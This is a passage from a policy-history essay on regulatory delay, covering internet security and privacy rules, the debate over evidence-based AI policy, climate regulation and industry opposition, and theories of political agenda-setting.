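ARPA also paid for the Arpanet and the internet. In *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988), David Clark, one of the internet's chief architects, listed its design goals in order of importance. The first was that communication must survive the loss of networks or of the gateways between them, and the last was that users' consumption of resources should be accountable. He stressed that a different order would have produced a different network. In 2013, he noticed that the list did not mention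 security and that the discussion of failures did not hint at deliberate attack. He had put security first when he drew up requirements for a new internet in about 2008.

This choice of priorities was defensible for a research network whose users mostly knew each other. But the agency had itself commissioned the warning, which weakens the claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

### The Morris worm

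On 2 November 1988 a program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, began copying itself across the internet. It exploited flaws in two common utility programs, guessed passwords, and moved between computers that were set up to accept connections from each other without a password. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the attack. Newspapers reported that the worm had infected 6,000 of some 60,000 computers, but that figure was extrapolated from an estimate that it had infected 10% of the machines at one university. A Harvard researcher estimated 1,000 to 3,000. The worm destroyed no files, though experts told GAO that slight changes would have enabled it to. University programmers cleared it from most sites within two days.

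DARPA founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) by the middle of the same month, with five staff at Carnegie Mellon University and more than a hundred specialists on call. This was fast, but CERT was cheap to add and forced nobody to change anything, because it could only recommend repairs.

The worm exposed weaknesses that a response team could not fix. Each site looked after its own security, often through a researcher who managed the computers part-time. More than a month after the worm, several software vendors had reportedly still not supplied repairs. In separate break-ins that autumn, intruders used a flaw that the University of California, Berkeley, had sent out a fix for in October. One victim had installed the fix on many computers but not on the one the intruders entered, and another was waiting for its vendor.

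GAO recommended that the president's science office set up a group to direct security across the whole internet. It released the report at a House hearing in July 1989. A GAO official said there that security had improved since the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses*. The science office did not intend to follow the recommendation, and GAO closed it as not implemented. In 1990, a jury convicted Morris under a 1986 computer crime law, which punished attackers but left vendors free to sell insecure software.

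### Letting companies lead

In the 1990s the government opened the internet to business and made waiting an explicit policy. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating online services as the publisher of what their users post. It also protects services that remove material in good faith. In 1995 a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could face a libel claim, partly because it moderated its message boards. That ruling gave other services a reason not to moderate at all.

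The Clinton administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* followed in July 1997. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. It asked companies to regulate themselves on privacy and said the administration would reconsider if they failed.

The government met two of the conditions for reasoned waiting by naming in that promise what it was waiting for and later checking whether it had happened. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, surveyed more than 1,400 websites in 1998. Only 14% of the general commercial sites in its sample told visitors anything about how they used personal information. By 2000 the figure had risen to 88%, but only 20% of the sites that collected personal details offered, even partly, all four protections the FTC looked for: notice, choice, access to one's own data, and security. In May 2000 the commissioners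 voted three to two to ask Congress for a privacy law.

Congress did not pass one. In October 2001 a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, announced that the agency would put more effort into enforcing existing laws instead. The responsible agency had seen the evidence and reached a decision, so the government could no longer say it was waiting to see whether self-regulation worked.

In May 1998, seven members of the L0pht, a group of Boston hackers, told a Senate committee that they could bring down the internet in thirty minutes. The senators were respectful, and in 2000 Congress strengthened security requirements for federal agencies. Software companies still had no general duty to make secure products, although the government was spending heavily at the time on the Year 2000 problem, a software fault with a fixed date.

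### What waiting bought and what it cost

The strongest argument for the American approach is that it protected online speech. Section 230 removed the risk of a lawsuit over every post. Without that protection, services would have had to check posts in advance or delete anything doubtful, and few could have afforded to host discussion, reviews or video from millions of strangers.

The internet's growth is harder to credit to deliberate waiting. The network grew from about 200 host computers in 1982 to more than 60,000 in early 1989, and the US government largely paid for it. The European Union adopted a general data protection law in 1995, just as the web was becoming commercial, and Europe produced few of the largest internet companies. But Europe also had divided national markets and less venture capital than the United States, so the comparison doesn't show how much the law mattered.

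Poor security was the clearest drawback of waiting. In 2017 attackers stole data on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw whose fix had been available for two months, much as intruders had done in 1988. Rules for manufacturers came much later. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, requires makers of connected products to build in security and supply updates. The duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting applies from September 2026, and most other duties apply from December 2027.

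Ware (1970), in *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls*, argued that government might have to regulate data banks to protect privacy, because their operators needed profits and might not care how clients used the data. He wanted safeguards in place before data banks spread, but the data banks spread first, and by the 2010s some of the world's richest companies depended on personal data. The EU replaced its 1995 law with the stricter General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, although the European Commission proposed loosening parts of it in November 2025. In the United States, California passed a general privacy law in 2018, and more than a dozen states followed. Congress considered national bills in 2022 and 2024 but passed neither, and the country still had no general federal privacy law at the start of 2026.

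Children's privacy is the exception. The FTC reported in June 1998 that 89% of children's websites collected personal details, and Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act that October. The law covers only children under 13, which probably made it easier to pass. The FTC updated its rules in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply.

Governments took far longer to address other harms to children. The American clearing house for reports of online child sexual exploitation received more than 36 million reports in 2023, although many were duplicates and the total partly reflects better detection. Researchers still dispute how much social media damages teenagers' mental health. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023 and began enforcing its main child-protection duties in July 2025, and Australia has required large platforms to keep out under-16s since December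 2025. In the United States, the Senate approved a child-safety bill by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House did not vote on it. A narrower federal law enacted in May 2025 gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing intimate images posted without consent.

### Five dates for security and for privacy

The table covers rules that bind private companies, so it leaves out laws that govern only federal agencies, such as the Privacy Act of 1974. It gives both dates where a date depends on the place or the type of harm.

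| Date | Security | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | April 1967 (Ware) | April 1967 (Ware) |
| Official acknowledgement | February 1970, shared military computers; June 1989, the internet | July 1973, computer records; June 1998, websites |
| Serious agenda attention | July 1989, House hearing | 1998, FTC survey and report |
| First binding rule | May 2002, US financial firms; October 2024, connected products in the EU | October 1995, EU; October 1998, US children under 13 |
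| Rule in effect | May 2003; December 2027 (due) | October 1998, EU; April 2000, US children under 13 |

The first security rule came 35 years after Ware's paper and about 14 years after the Morris worm. Measuring the delay from the worm is fairer to lawmakers, since few people outside government and universities used networks before then.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

The argument for waiting has returned in debates over artificial intelligence, now as a demand for evidence of harm. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he said that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani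 took a more careful position that year, requiring a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that such a standard can prevent anyone from gathering the evidence it requires. Companies choose what to disclose about their systems, and lawyers advise them against writing down dangers because an opponent can use the documents in court. Slow social effects are harder to measure than a model's test scores, and there is no record of a harm that has never happened. A government that waits for proof may therefore wait indefinitely.

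The paper's answer depends on the kind of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register their largest models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Weak evidence is a reason to adopt these rules sooner, because they produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list fifteen such measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety.

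Some of their supporting arguments are weaker. They compare recent calls for evidence to a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress, which advised against acting on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The resemblance is uncomfortable, but the same words would have been good advice about a false alarm. They also note that five of Bommasani's co-authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose, which is a reason to read it warily but does not refute it. And they use the Challenger disaster to show how a run of successes can hide a danger, although NASA already had evidence of O-ring damage in its files.

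Before July 2003, when California began requiring companies to tell residents about stolen personal data, a company could usually keep a breach quiet. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint, which had sold personal records to criminals posing as customers, at first notified only Californians. After an outcry, it also notified roughly 110,000 people elsewhere, and most other states soon passed similar laws. California's modest reporting requirement had revealed a problem that lawmakers could not have measured by waiting.

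Process rules have drawbacks too. Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which may be true for the largest developers but less so for small ones. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on American AI policy, describes another risk, "information capture", in which companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. This could get worse if nobody independent checks the reports.

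The two sides disagree less than their slogans imply. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. In the worked example above, a regulator that expects no evidence can do no better than adopt the rule at once, at a cost of 50, while one that expects evidence within the year can wait at an average cost of 35. The regulator could therefore justify paying up to 15 for a reporting rule that made the evidence arrive, even though there is an even chance that the technology is harmless.

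## Organised opposition and climate change

In the worked example above, waiting for evidence stopped being the cheaper choice once the industry had a good chance of blocking the later rule. Companies that expect to lose money from a rule have a strong incentive to use the delay to try to block it, and the people it would protect are seldom as well organised.

### Concentrated costs and spread-out benefits

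The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule would cost ten companies $100 million each and be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $3 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion. If a campaign to defeat the rule costs $20 million, any one company would come out ahead by paying for all of it. A citizen who gives money to the other side has only $10 at stake, and one small donation will not change the result.

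Under Olson's condition, a member of a group will pay for something that benefits the whole group only if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *V* is the group's total gain, *F* is the member's share of it and *C* is the cost. For each company, *F* × *V* is a tenth of $1 billion, or $100 million, which is five times the cost of the campaign. For a citizen, it is $10. The rule can therefore fail even though its benefits are three times its costs.

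In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by who pays and who gains.

| | Few people gain | Many people gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Few people pay** | Interest-group politics, such as labour law, where unions face employers | Entrepreneurial politics, such as pollution limits |
| **Many people pay** | Client politics, such as a subsidy for one industry | Majoritarian politics, such as state pensions |

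Wilson thought it remarkable that laws ever pass when a few pay for them and many benefit. Such laws need someone to take up the public's cause, usually with the help of a scandal or crisis. The campaigner Ralph Nader did this for car safety in 1966, after General Motors admitted hiring detectives to investigate him.

A limit on carbon emissions is an extreme case, because most of the people it would help live abroad or have not been born, and so cannot vote on it. But it does not fit Wilson's scheme perfectly, because a carbon tax also raises drivers' fuel bills, and some companies, such as wind turbine makers, stand to gain.

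### Ways of buying time

A company that cannot refute a warning can still argue that the evidence is incomplete. In 1969, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." The tactic works because the burden of proof usually falls on whoever wants a new rule.

Oil, coal, car and electricity companies set up the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions. In 1995 its own scientific advisers drafted a paper for members accepting that the basic science of the greenhouse effect "cannot be denied", but the coalition kept disputing the science in public. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, drafted a plan that defined victory as average citizens recognising "uncertainties in climate science".

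Opponents of climate action also lobby lawmakers directly. The sociologist Robert Brulle (2018) found that organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying the US Congress on climate legislation between 2000 and 2016. Electricity, fossil fuel and transport companies outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

Companies can also shift responsibility to their customers. In the mid-2000s the oil company BP advertised the idea of a personal "carbon footprint" and put a footprint calculator online. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) tested whether easy remedies weaken support for harder ones. In their experiments, people were less likely to support a carbon tax if they could also choose a policy that signed households up for green electricity by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the default would achieve and how little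 the tax would cost. This suggests that BP's message was useful to the company, but it does not show that the campaign changed any law.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

A company's private records can show whether it believed the doubts it spread, and Exxon's are unusually full. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 papers that company scientists published between 1982 and 2014. Twelve of these 104 documents contained a total of 16 global temperature projections. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners.

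The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures recorded up to 2019, or up to the year the projection ended. They counted a projection as accurate if the difference between the projected and observed trends was within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections passed, or 63%. Some were high and low versions of the same forecast, and if each graph or table counts only once, ten of 12 passed, or 83%. A second test allowed for the uncertainty in 1982 about how much carbon dioxide people would emit. Three-quarters passed that test, whether each projection was counted separately or each graph or table only once.

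The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, matching those of academic and government scientists within the margin of error. Supran and colleagues also calculated skill scores, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming that temperatures would not change. Exxon's own models averaged 72%. The predictions that the NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% (Harvard Gazette, 2023).

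The accuracy test was fairly lenient, since a projection with wide error bars passes more easily. The earliest projection, which Exxon had taken from outside research in 1977, was much too warm and did worse than a forecast of no change. Two of the three researchers disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies.

ExxonMobil's spokesman, Todd Spitler, replied that people who talk about how "Exxon Knew" are "wrong in their conclusions", according to Fortune (2023). He said that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that its researchers had published more than 50 peer-reviewed papers. The study supports his claim about the company's understanding, because it found that Exxon knew about as much as academic scientists did. Five of the twelve documents with projections were published papers, so the company did not keep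 all of its forecasts secret.

But the reply does not explain what the company's leaders told the public. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections were based on "completely unproven climate models, or more often, sheer speculation". Supran and Oreskes had found in an earlier study that most of the public communications they examined from Mobil and ExxonMobil promoted doubt, while Exxon's internal documents overwhelmingly acknowledged that people were warming the planet. Mobil was separate from Exxon until they merged in 1999, so its earlier advertisements are weaker evidence about Exxon.

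These files make information avoidance unlikely, at least among the scientists and the managers who read their briefings. Exxon paid for the research and circulated the results. Its interest in selling oil is enough to explain the doubt it expressed in public. The files cannot show how much that doubt delayed regulation, because governments had their own scientists and warnings.

### From the first warning to Kyoto

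In November 1965, President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers reported that burning fossil fuels was adding carbon dioxide to the air and might cause marked changes in climate by 2000. The only remedy they discussed was scattering reflective particles over the oceans, and they did not suggest burning less fuel.

In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The oceans would absorb heat and hide the warming for decades. The foreword to the panel's report therefore concluded that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". Asbestos diseases, which are also slow to appear, posed the same problem.

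Congress held occasional hearings but began to pay serious attention in June 1988, during a severe drought and heatwave. Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident the warming trend was real, and that summer senators introduced bills to limit emissions. Later that year two United Nations bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which scientists assess the evidence on climate change for governments.

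Governments adopted the United Nations climate convention in May 1992, and the United States was the first industrialised nation to ratify it, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. President George H. W. Bush had insisted that the treaty contain no binding limits, so rich countries only had to aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. When President Bill Clinton proposed an energy tax in 1993, manufacturers and energy companies campaigned against it, and the Senate dropped it.

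By 1997 governments were negotiating binding limits on rich countries' emissions, to be agreed in Kyoto that December. In July the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It opposed any treaty that bound rich countries without also binding developing ones over the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy.

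The first condition reflects the free-rider problem. Suppose avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions costs $40 and prevents $100 of damage worldwide. A country that would suffer a tenth of that damage would spend $40 to save itself $10. It would gain if every country made the cut, but it would gain more if all the others did and it did not. The 1987 ozone treaty shows that governments can solve this problem, but replacing chlorofluorocarbons was far cheaper than replacing fossil fuels.

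Some of the 95 senators wanted a treaty and saw the resolution as advice to the negotiators, so the vote does not show that all of them were free-riding. Industry groups made the same argument as the resolution in a $13 million advertising campaign that autumn, with the slogan that the treaty was not global and would not work. Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

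### American rules and their repeal

The Supreme Court opened another route in 2007, when it ruled that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its endangerment finding, a formal conclusion that these gases threaten public health and welfare. *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, describes how the finding led to the first federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in 2010.

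Congress was then considering a broader law, the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped national emissions and let companies trade permits. The House passed it by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, but Senate leaders gave up in July 2010 without a vote. Meng and Rode (2019) estimated that lobbying cut the bill's chances from 55% to 42%. They used share prices and betting on the bill's chances to work out which companies expected to gain or lose, and compared this with what those companies spent on lobbying. The figure depends heavily on their model, but it suggests that lobbying did real damage to a bill that might have failed anyway, during a recession and in a Senate where it needed 60 votes of 100.

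The Paris Agreement of December 2015 did not go to the US Senate for approval. Each country sets its own target and must report on it, but has no legal duty to meet it, so President Barack Obama could join on his own authority. Later presidents could leave in the same way.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered about $370 billion over ten years, mostly as tax credits for clean energy, electric cars and factories. Budget rules let the Senate pass it with a simple majority, which would not have been possible for a cap on emissions. In Wilson's terms, Congress was trying to move climate policy away from measures with concentrated losers, who would fight them, and towards subsidies with concentrated winners, who were supposed to defend them.

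In March 2025, 21 House Republicans, many with new factories in their districts, signed a letter defending the clean-energy tax credits. Nearly all of them voted that July for a law that ended the credits for electric cars and phased out those for wind and solar power. Credits for carbon capture and nuclear power, which had more Republican support, survived.

The Trump administration then withdrew the rules themselves. In February 2026, the EPA rescinded the endangerment finding and every greenhouse gas standard for road vehicles, according to its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). It claimed savings of over $1.3 trillion, a figure that excludes the damage from extra warming. In September, the EPA (2026) announced that it was repealing most of the 2024 carbon standards for power plants and proposed to repeal the rest. Power plants are the country's second-largest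 source of greenhouse gases, according to ABC News' *What to know as EPA announces repeal of power plant emissions limits* (2026).

Doubt about the science played little part in the EPA's legal case for rescinding the endangerment finding. When the agency proposed the repeal in 2025, it cited an Energy Department report that played down the dangers of climate change, but Pillion (2026) reported in *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal* that the final rule left the report out. The agency argued instead that the Clean Air Act gave it no power to act on global climate change, whatever the science showed. This is close to what Cohen called implicatory denial, in which people deny only that a fact obliges them to act.

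Environmental groups, including Earthjustice, are challenging the EPA's repeal of the endangerment finding in court (*Trump's EPA Rolled Back the 'Endangerment Finding.' We're Taking Them to Court*, 2026). The repeal may not suit the oil industry either. Oil companies and the Justice Department have argued in a Supreme Court case over climate damages that states must leave greenhouse gases to the EPA, and Chemnick (2026) explains in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* that the repeal weakens this argument.

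The United States also completed its exit from the Paris Agreement in January 2026. It will leave the 1992 convention as well, on 27 February 2027, according to a United Nations notice, *United States of America* (2026). No other country has announced that it will leave. The federal government did not attend the November 2026 climate summit, but US lawmakers, governors and former officials did, encouraged by the Democrats' victories in that month's congressional elections. Volcovici (2026) reported in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* that they promised the country would rejoin Paris.

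### Five dates on two sides of the Atlantic

| Date | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | November 1965; July 1979 for an agreed estimate of warming | The same |
| Official acknowledgement | October 1992, ratification of the climate convention; December 2009, the EPA's finding | November 1988, European Commission paper on the greenhouse effect |
| Serious agenda attention | June 1988, Senate hearing and bills | October 1990, ministers' target for stabilising emissions |
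| First binding rule | May 2010, vehicles | October 2003, power stations and heavy industry |
| Rule in effect | 2011, for model-year 2012 cars; repealed February 2026 | January 2005, still in force |

The table includes only national or union-wide rules written to limit greenhouse gases. It leaves out the rules that California and several other states adopted, as well as fuel economy rules, which cut emissions from the 1970s on as a side effect of saving oil.

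The United States took 45 years to adopt its first binding rule, and the EU took 38. That gap is smaller than their reputations suggest, and they differed more in what they did afterwards. The EU tightened its rules and extended them to more industries, while American presidents replaced their predecessors' rules. No existing American power plant ever had to meet a federal carbon limit, because the Supreme Court suspended the first attempt in 2016 and the EPA repealed the 2024 limits before companies had to comply.

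### How Europe got its rule

European governments ran into the same opposition at first. In 1992 the European Commission proposed a tax on carbon and energy, which would apply only if Europe's main competitors adopted similar measures. Industry lobbied hard against it. Tax laws needed the consent of every member state, Britain refused, and the proposal failed.

The EU's 2003 emissions trading law capped emissions and let companies buy and sell permits within the cap. As an environmental law, it needed only a weighted majority of member states, so no single government could block it. Governments also gave companies almost all of the permits free, so the EU in effect paid the industries most able to stop the law. Power companies passed the market price of those permits on to their customers and made large profits.

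That made the early scheme weak. Governments handed out too many permits, and the price fell almost to zero in 2007. Even so, Bayer and Aklin (2020) estimated that EU emissions between 2008 and 2016 were 3.8% lower than they would have been without the scheme. Once the system was in place and some companies had an interest in keeping it, the EU cut the supply of permits and began auctioning more of them.

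Europe also had less to lose from cutting fossil fuel use, because it imports most of its oil and gas, while the United States is the world's largest producer of both. Using 1990 as the base year made Europe's cuts easier to achieve, because East German factories closed soon after reunification and Britain was switching from coal to gas for reasons unrelated to climate. By 2023, EU emissions were more than a third below their 1990 level, while American emissions had barely fallen, although the American population had grown much faster. Rules do not explain all of that difference. Emissions from American power plants fell by about 40% after 2005 without a federal limit, largely because gas became cheaper than coal.

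### Opposition, free-riding or plain cost?

Free-riding alone cannot explain the record of climate policy. The EU adopted its trading scheme two years after the United States had rejected Kyoto, even though it could expect American companies to benefit from European restraint. Finland, Sweden, Norway and Denmark introduced carbon taxes between 1990 and 1992, although none of these countries is large enough to affect the climate noticeably. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020) argues from evidence of this kind that governments respond mainly to domestic fights between the winners and losers from climate policy.

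Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) object that a free-rider does too little whatever others do, so a lack of reaction to other countries' choices is not evidence against free-riding. They are right about the theory, but this does not explain why some countries acted early. Free-riding better explains how far those countries went. Sweden soon gave its manufacturers, who compete abroad, a much lower carbon tax rate than households paid, and the EU's free permits served a similar purpose.

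Cost explains more of the delay than organised opposition does. Solar power and batteries were too expensive in the 1990s to replace fossil fuels on a large scale, and people dislike paying more for fuel even when no company campaigns against it. Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016, when its opponents had little money, and a carbon fee in 2018, when oil companies spent over $30 million against it. Support was 41% the first time and 43% the second. The two proposals differed, so this is not a clean test, but the first failed without an expensive campaign against it. In November 2025 EU ministers agreed to delay a carbon price on heating and road fuel until 2028, because it would fall directly on households.

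Organised opposition explains the American record on climate change from 1989 onwards better than cost or free-riding does. Clean energy was far cheaper in 2025 than in 2009, and other countries were doing more by then, but the United States repealed its climate rules anyway. The opposition worked directly through lobbying and indirectly through the Republican Party, which had come to treat climate regulation as its opponents' cause. Solution aversion, the tendency to doubt a problem when one dislikes the proposed remedy, and voters' habit of following their party's leaders probably made doubt about climate change more persuasive to Republicans.

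Europe had lobbyists too, so lobbying alone does not explain the delay. The contrast with Europe suggests that opponents did the most damage where decision rules gave them many chances to block action, and where a new government could undo a regulation without passing a law. Fossil fuel wealth gave them more reason to use those chances. With only two cases that differ in so many ways, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

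None of these explanations accounts well for the first 23 years, from 1965 to 1988. There was no serious proposal to limit carbon emissions, so industry had nothing to lobby against, voters had no bill to resent and governments had no treaty to free-ride on. Johnson's advisers had warned of climate change in a public report, but for most of that time hardly anyone in Congress was working on it.

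## Limited attention and how issues reach the agenda

Congress took up climate change quite abruptly. Vedlitz, Lindquist and colleagues (2010), in *Utilization of Science-Based Information on Climate Change in Decision Making*, searched congressional records for "climate change", "global warming" and "greenhouse gas". They found two hearings from 1969 to 1984, then three in 1987, eight in 1988 and 21 in 1989. The search missed some hearings that used older language, such as one in 1981 on carbon dioxide and climate, but a change in vocabulary is unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

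Carbon dioxide had been building up steadily all that time, and scientists' estimate of its effect had changed little since 1979. But the policy agenda had changed. The policy agenda is the short list of problems that officials are paying serious attention to at a given time, and agenda-setting is the process that determines which problems get onto it.

### Scarce time, staff and jurisdiction

Members of Congress introduce more than 10,000 bills in a typical two-year term, and a few hundred become law. Committees do most of the sorting. A chair who wants a hearing has to find a free date and announce it at least a week ahead, and even a minor issue takes a whole hearing. Committees held 15,435 hearings between 1996 and 2006, or about 1,400 a year, according to data in Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*. The data divide public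 policy into 233 subjects, so an equal split would give each subject about six hearings a year.

Staff are scarce too, and they do most of the reading. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House cut committee staff by about a third, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, whose experts had written reports on technical subjects for members since the 1970s.

Jurisdiction is the third constraint. Vedlitz and colleagues describe American climate policy as fragmented, with several committees sharing the lawmaking and about a dozen departments and agencies sharing the research. Each could reasonably think climate change was mainly someone else's job. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) reviews research suggesting that news coverage is more likely to prompt action when one body is clearly responsible for a problem.

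A committee cannot hold two hearings in the same room at the same hour, so some neglect is unavoidable.

### Non-decisions

Other problems stay off the agenda because somebody wants them kept off. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that a group can exercise power by shaping rules and customs so that only issues harmless to it come up for decision. Their 1963 paper "Decisions and Nondecisions" defined "nondecision-making" as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

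Matthew Crenson tested the idea on air pollution in a 1971 book, *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*. East Chicago, an industrial town in Indiana, passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Neighbouring Gary did not pass one until 1962. One company, U.S. Steel, had built Gary and dominated its economy, yet it hardly campaigned on the subject. Crenson concluded that people in Gary held back because they expected the company to object.

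It is hard to prove why something did not happen. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) argues that the concept of nondecisions confuses issues that someone covertly suppressed with issues that never arose because the system as a whole was biased against them. Crenson partly met this objection by finding a similar town where the issue did reach the agenda. A record of someone asking for a hearing and being turned down would also help.

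Suppression is a weak explanation for the lack of attention to climate change before 1988, because there was no serious proposal for industry to keep off the agenda. People in a country built around cheap fuel may have been slow to see fuel as a problem, but this vaguer kind of non-decision is hard to distinguish from ordinary neglect.

### Kingdon's three streams

In the late 1970s, the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists about which issues occupied them and why. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely independent streams of activity.

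In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should deal with. They may notice a sudden event, a changing indicator such as a rising death rate, or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists circulate proposals and revise them for years. The proposals that survive tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to vote for them. The politics stream consists of the public mood, elections, changes of government and pressure from organised groups.

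A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. A disaster or an election can open one without notice, but some open on a schedule, such as when a law expires. A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that invests effort in a proposal and pushes it when a window opens. Entrepreneurs often have their solution before officials recognise the problem.

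American law on acid rain followed this sequence. By the 1970s scientists had linked acid rain to sulphur dioxide, much of it from coal-fired power plants. Members of Congress introduced bills throughout the 1980s, but President Ronald Reagan and Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who led the Senate's Democrats, opposed them. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, promoted a plan to cap total emissions and let power companies trade permits, which was expected to cost less than making every plant install the same equipment. In 1988 voters elected George H. W. Bush, who had campaigned on the environment. In 1989 George Mitchell, from Maine, where the acid rain fell, replaced Byrd as Senate majority leader. The Environmental Defense Fund helped the White House draft its bill, and Congress passed the cap in 1990.

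Climate change reached the agenda in the same years, but no proposal for addressing it was nearly as cheap or as well developed. In 1990 Congress passed the Global Change Research Act, which only coordinated federal research. Scientists had that proposal ready, and no industry stood to lose from it.

Kingdon's framework makes it easy to explain outcomes after the fact, which is also its main weakness. After any law has passed, a historian can find a problem, a proposal and some favourable politics that preceded it. If a bill fails, the historian can say that the window closed. No outcome would count against the theory unless someone recorded beforehand which windows were open and what should follow. The claim that these three streams run independently is also doubtful, because the experiments on solution aversion found that people judge problems partly by the remedies on offer. The framework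 is still a useful checklist, and Daniel Schiff has used it to study how AI entered American policy.

### Long calm and sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed a theory of when issues reach the political agenda. They called it punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of stability interrupted by short bursts of change.

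Specialists run most policies out of public view. A committee, an agency and the affected industry share an understanding of what the policy is for, and they absorb small complaints through negative feedback, in which a disturbance produces a reaction that cancels it. Critics can break the arrangement by changing how people see the policy, or by taking their case to a court, a state government or another committee. Positive feedback then follows, as new participants attract others and each round of attention produces more.

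American nuclear power is a leading example. After the Second World War, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, overseen by a single congressional committee that favoured the industry. From the late 1960s, scientists and local groups raised safety concerns with courts, states and rival committees. Press coverage became more critical and Congress held more hearings. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and the committee in 1977, both before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

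Positive feedback can sustain attention to an issue after its original cause has ended. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) describes how rising crime in the United States drew news coverage and public concern in the mid-1980s, which led to more policymaking and then to more coverage. The cycle continued after crime had stopped rising.

Budgets provide the broadest evidence. If governments adjusted each programme in proportion to many independent signals about how much it was needed, the yearly changes should roughly follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a change of more than 30 points would occur about three times in a thousand, and one of more than 50 points about once in 1.7 million.

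Jones and Baumgartner found that most yearly changes in American federal spending since the 1940s were tiny and a few were huge. Tiny and huge changes were both more common than in a bell curve, and moderate changes were less common. Later research found the same pattern in several other Western democracies.

Statisticians measure this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the square of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Suppose 45 of 100 budget lines rise by 1%, 45 fall by 1%, five rise by 20% and five fall by 20%. The variance is 40.9, the average fourth power is about 16,001, and the kurtosis is about 9.6.

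Some researchers went further and argued that the tails follow a power law, a precise formula for how quickly changes become rarer as they get larger. Poliscidata's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* summarises a 2020 warning by Fatke, Breunig and Jones that the usual graph can make other distributions look like power laws. Their warning weakens claims about the exact shape of the tails more than the finding that they are fat. Budgets can also jump because of a war or a change in accounting, so a fat tail does not prove that officials neglected a problem.

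### How steady evidence can produce a jump

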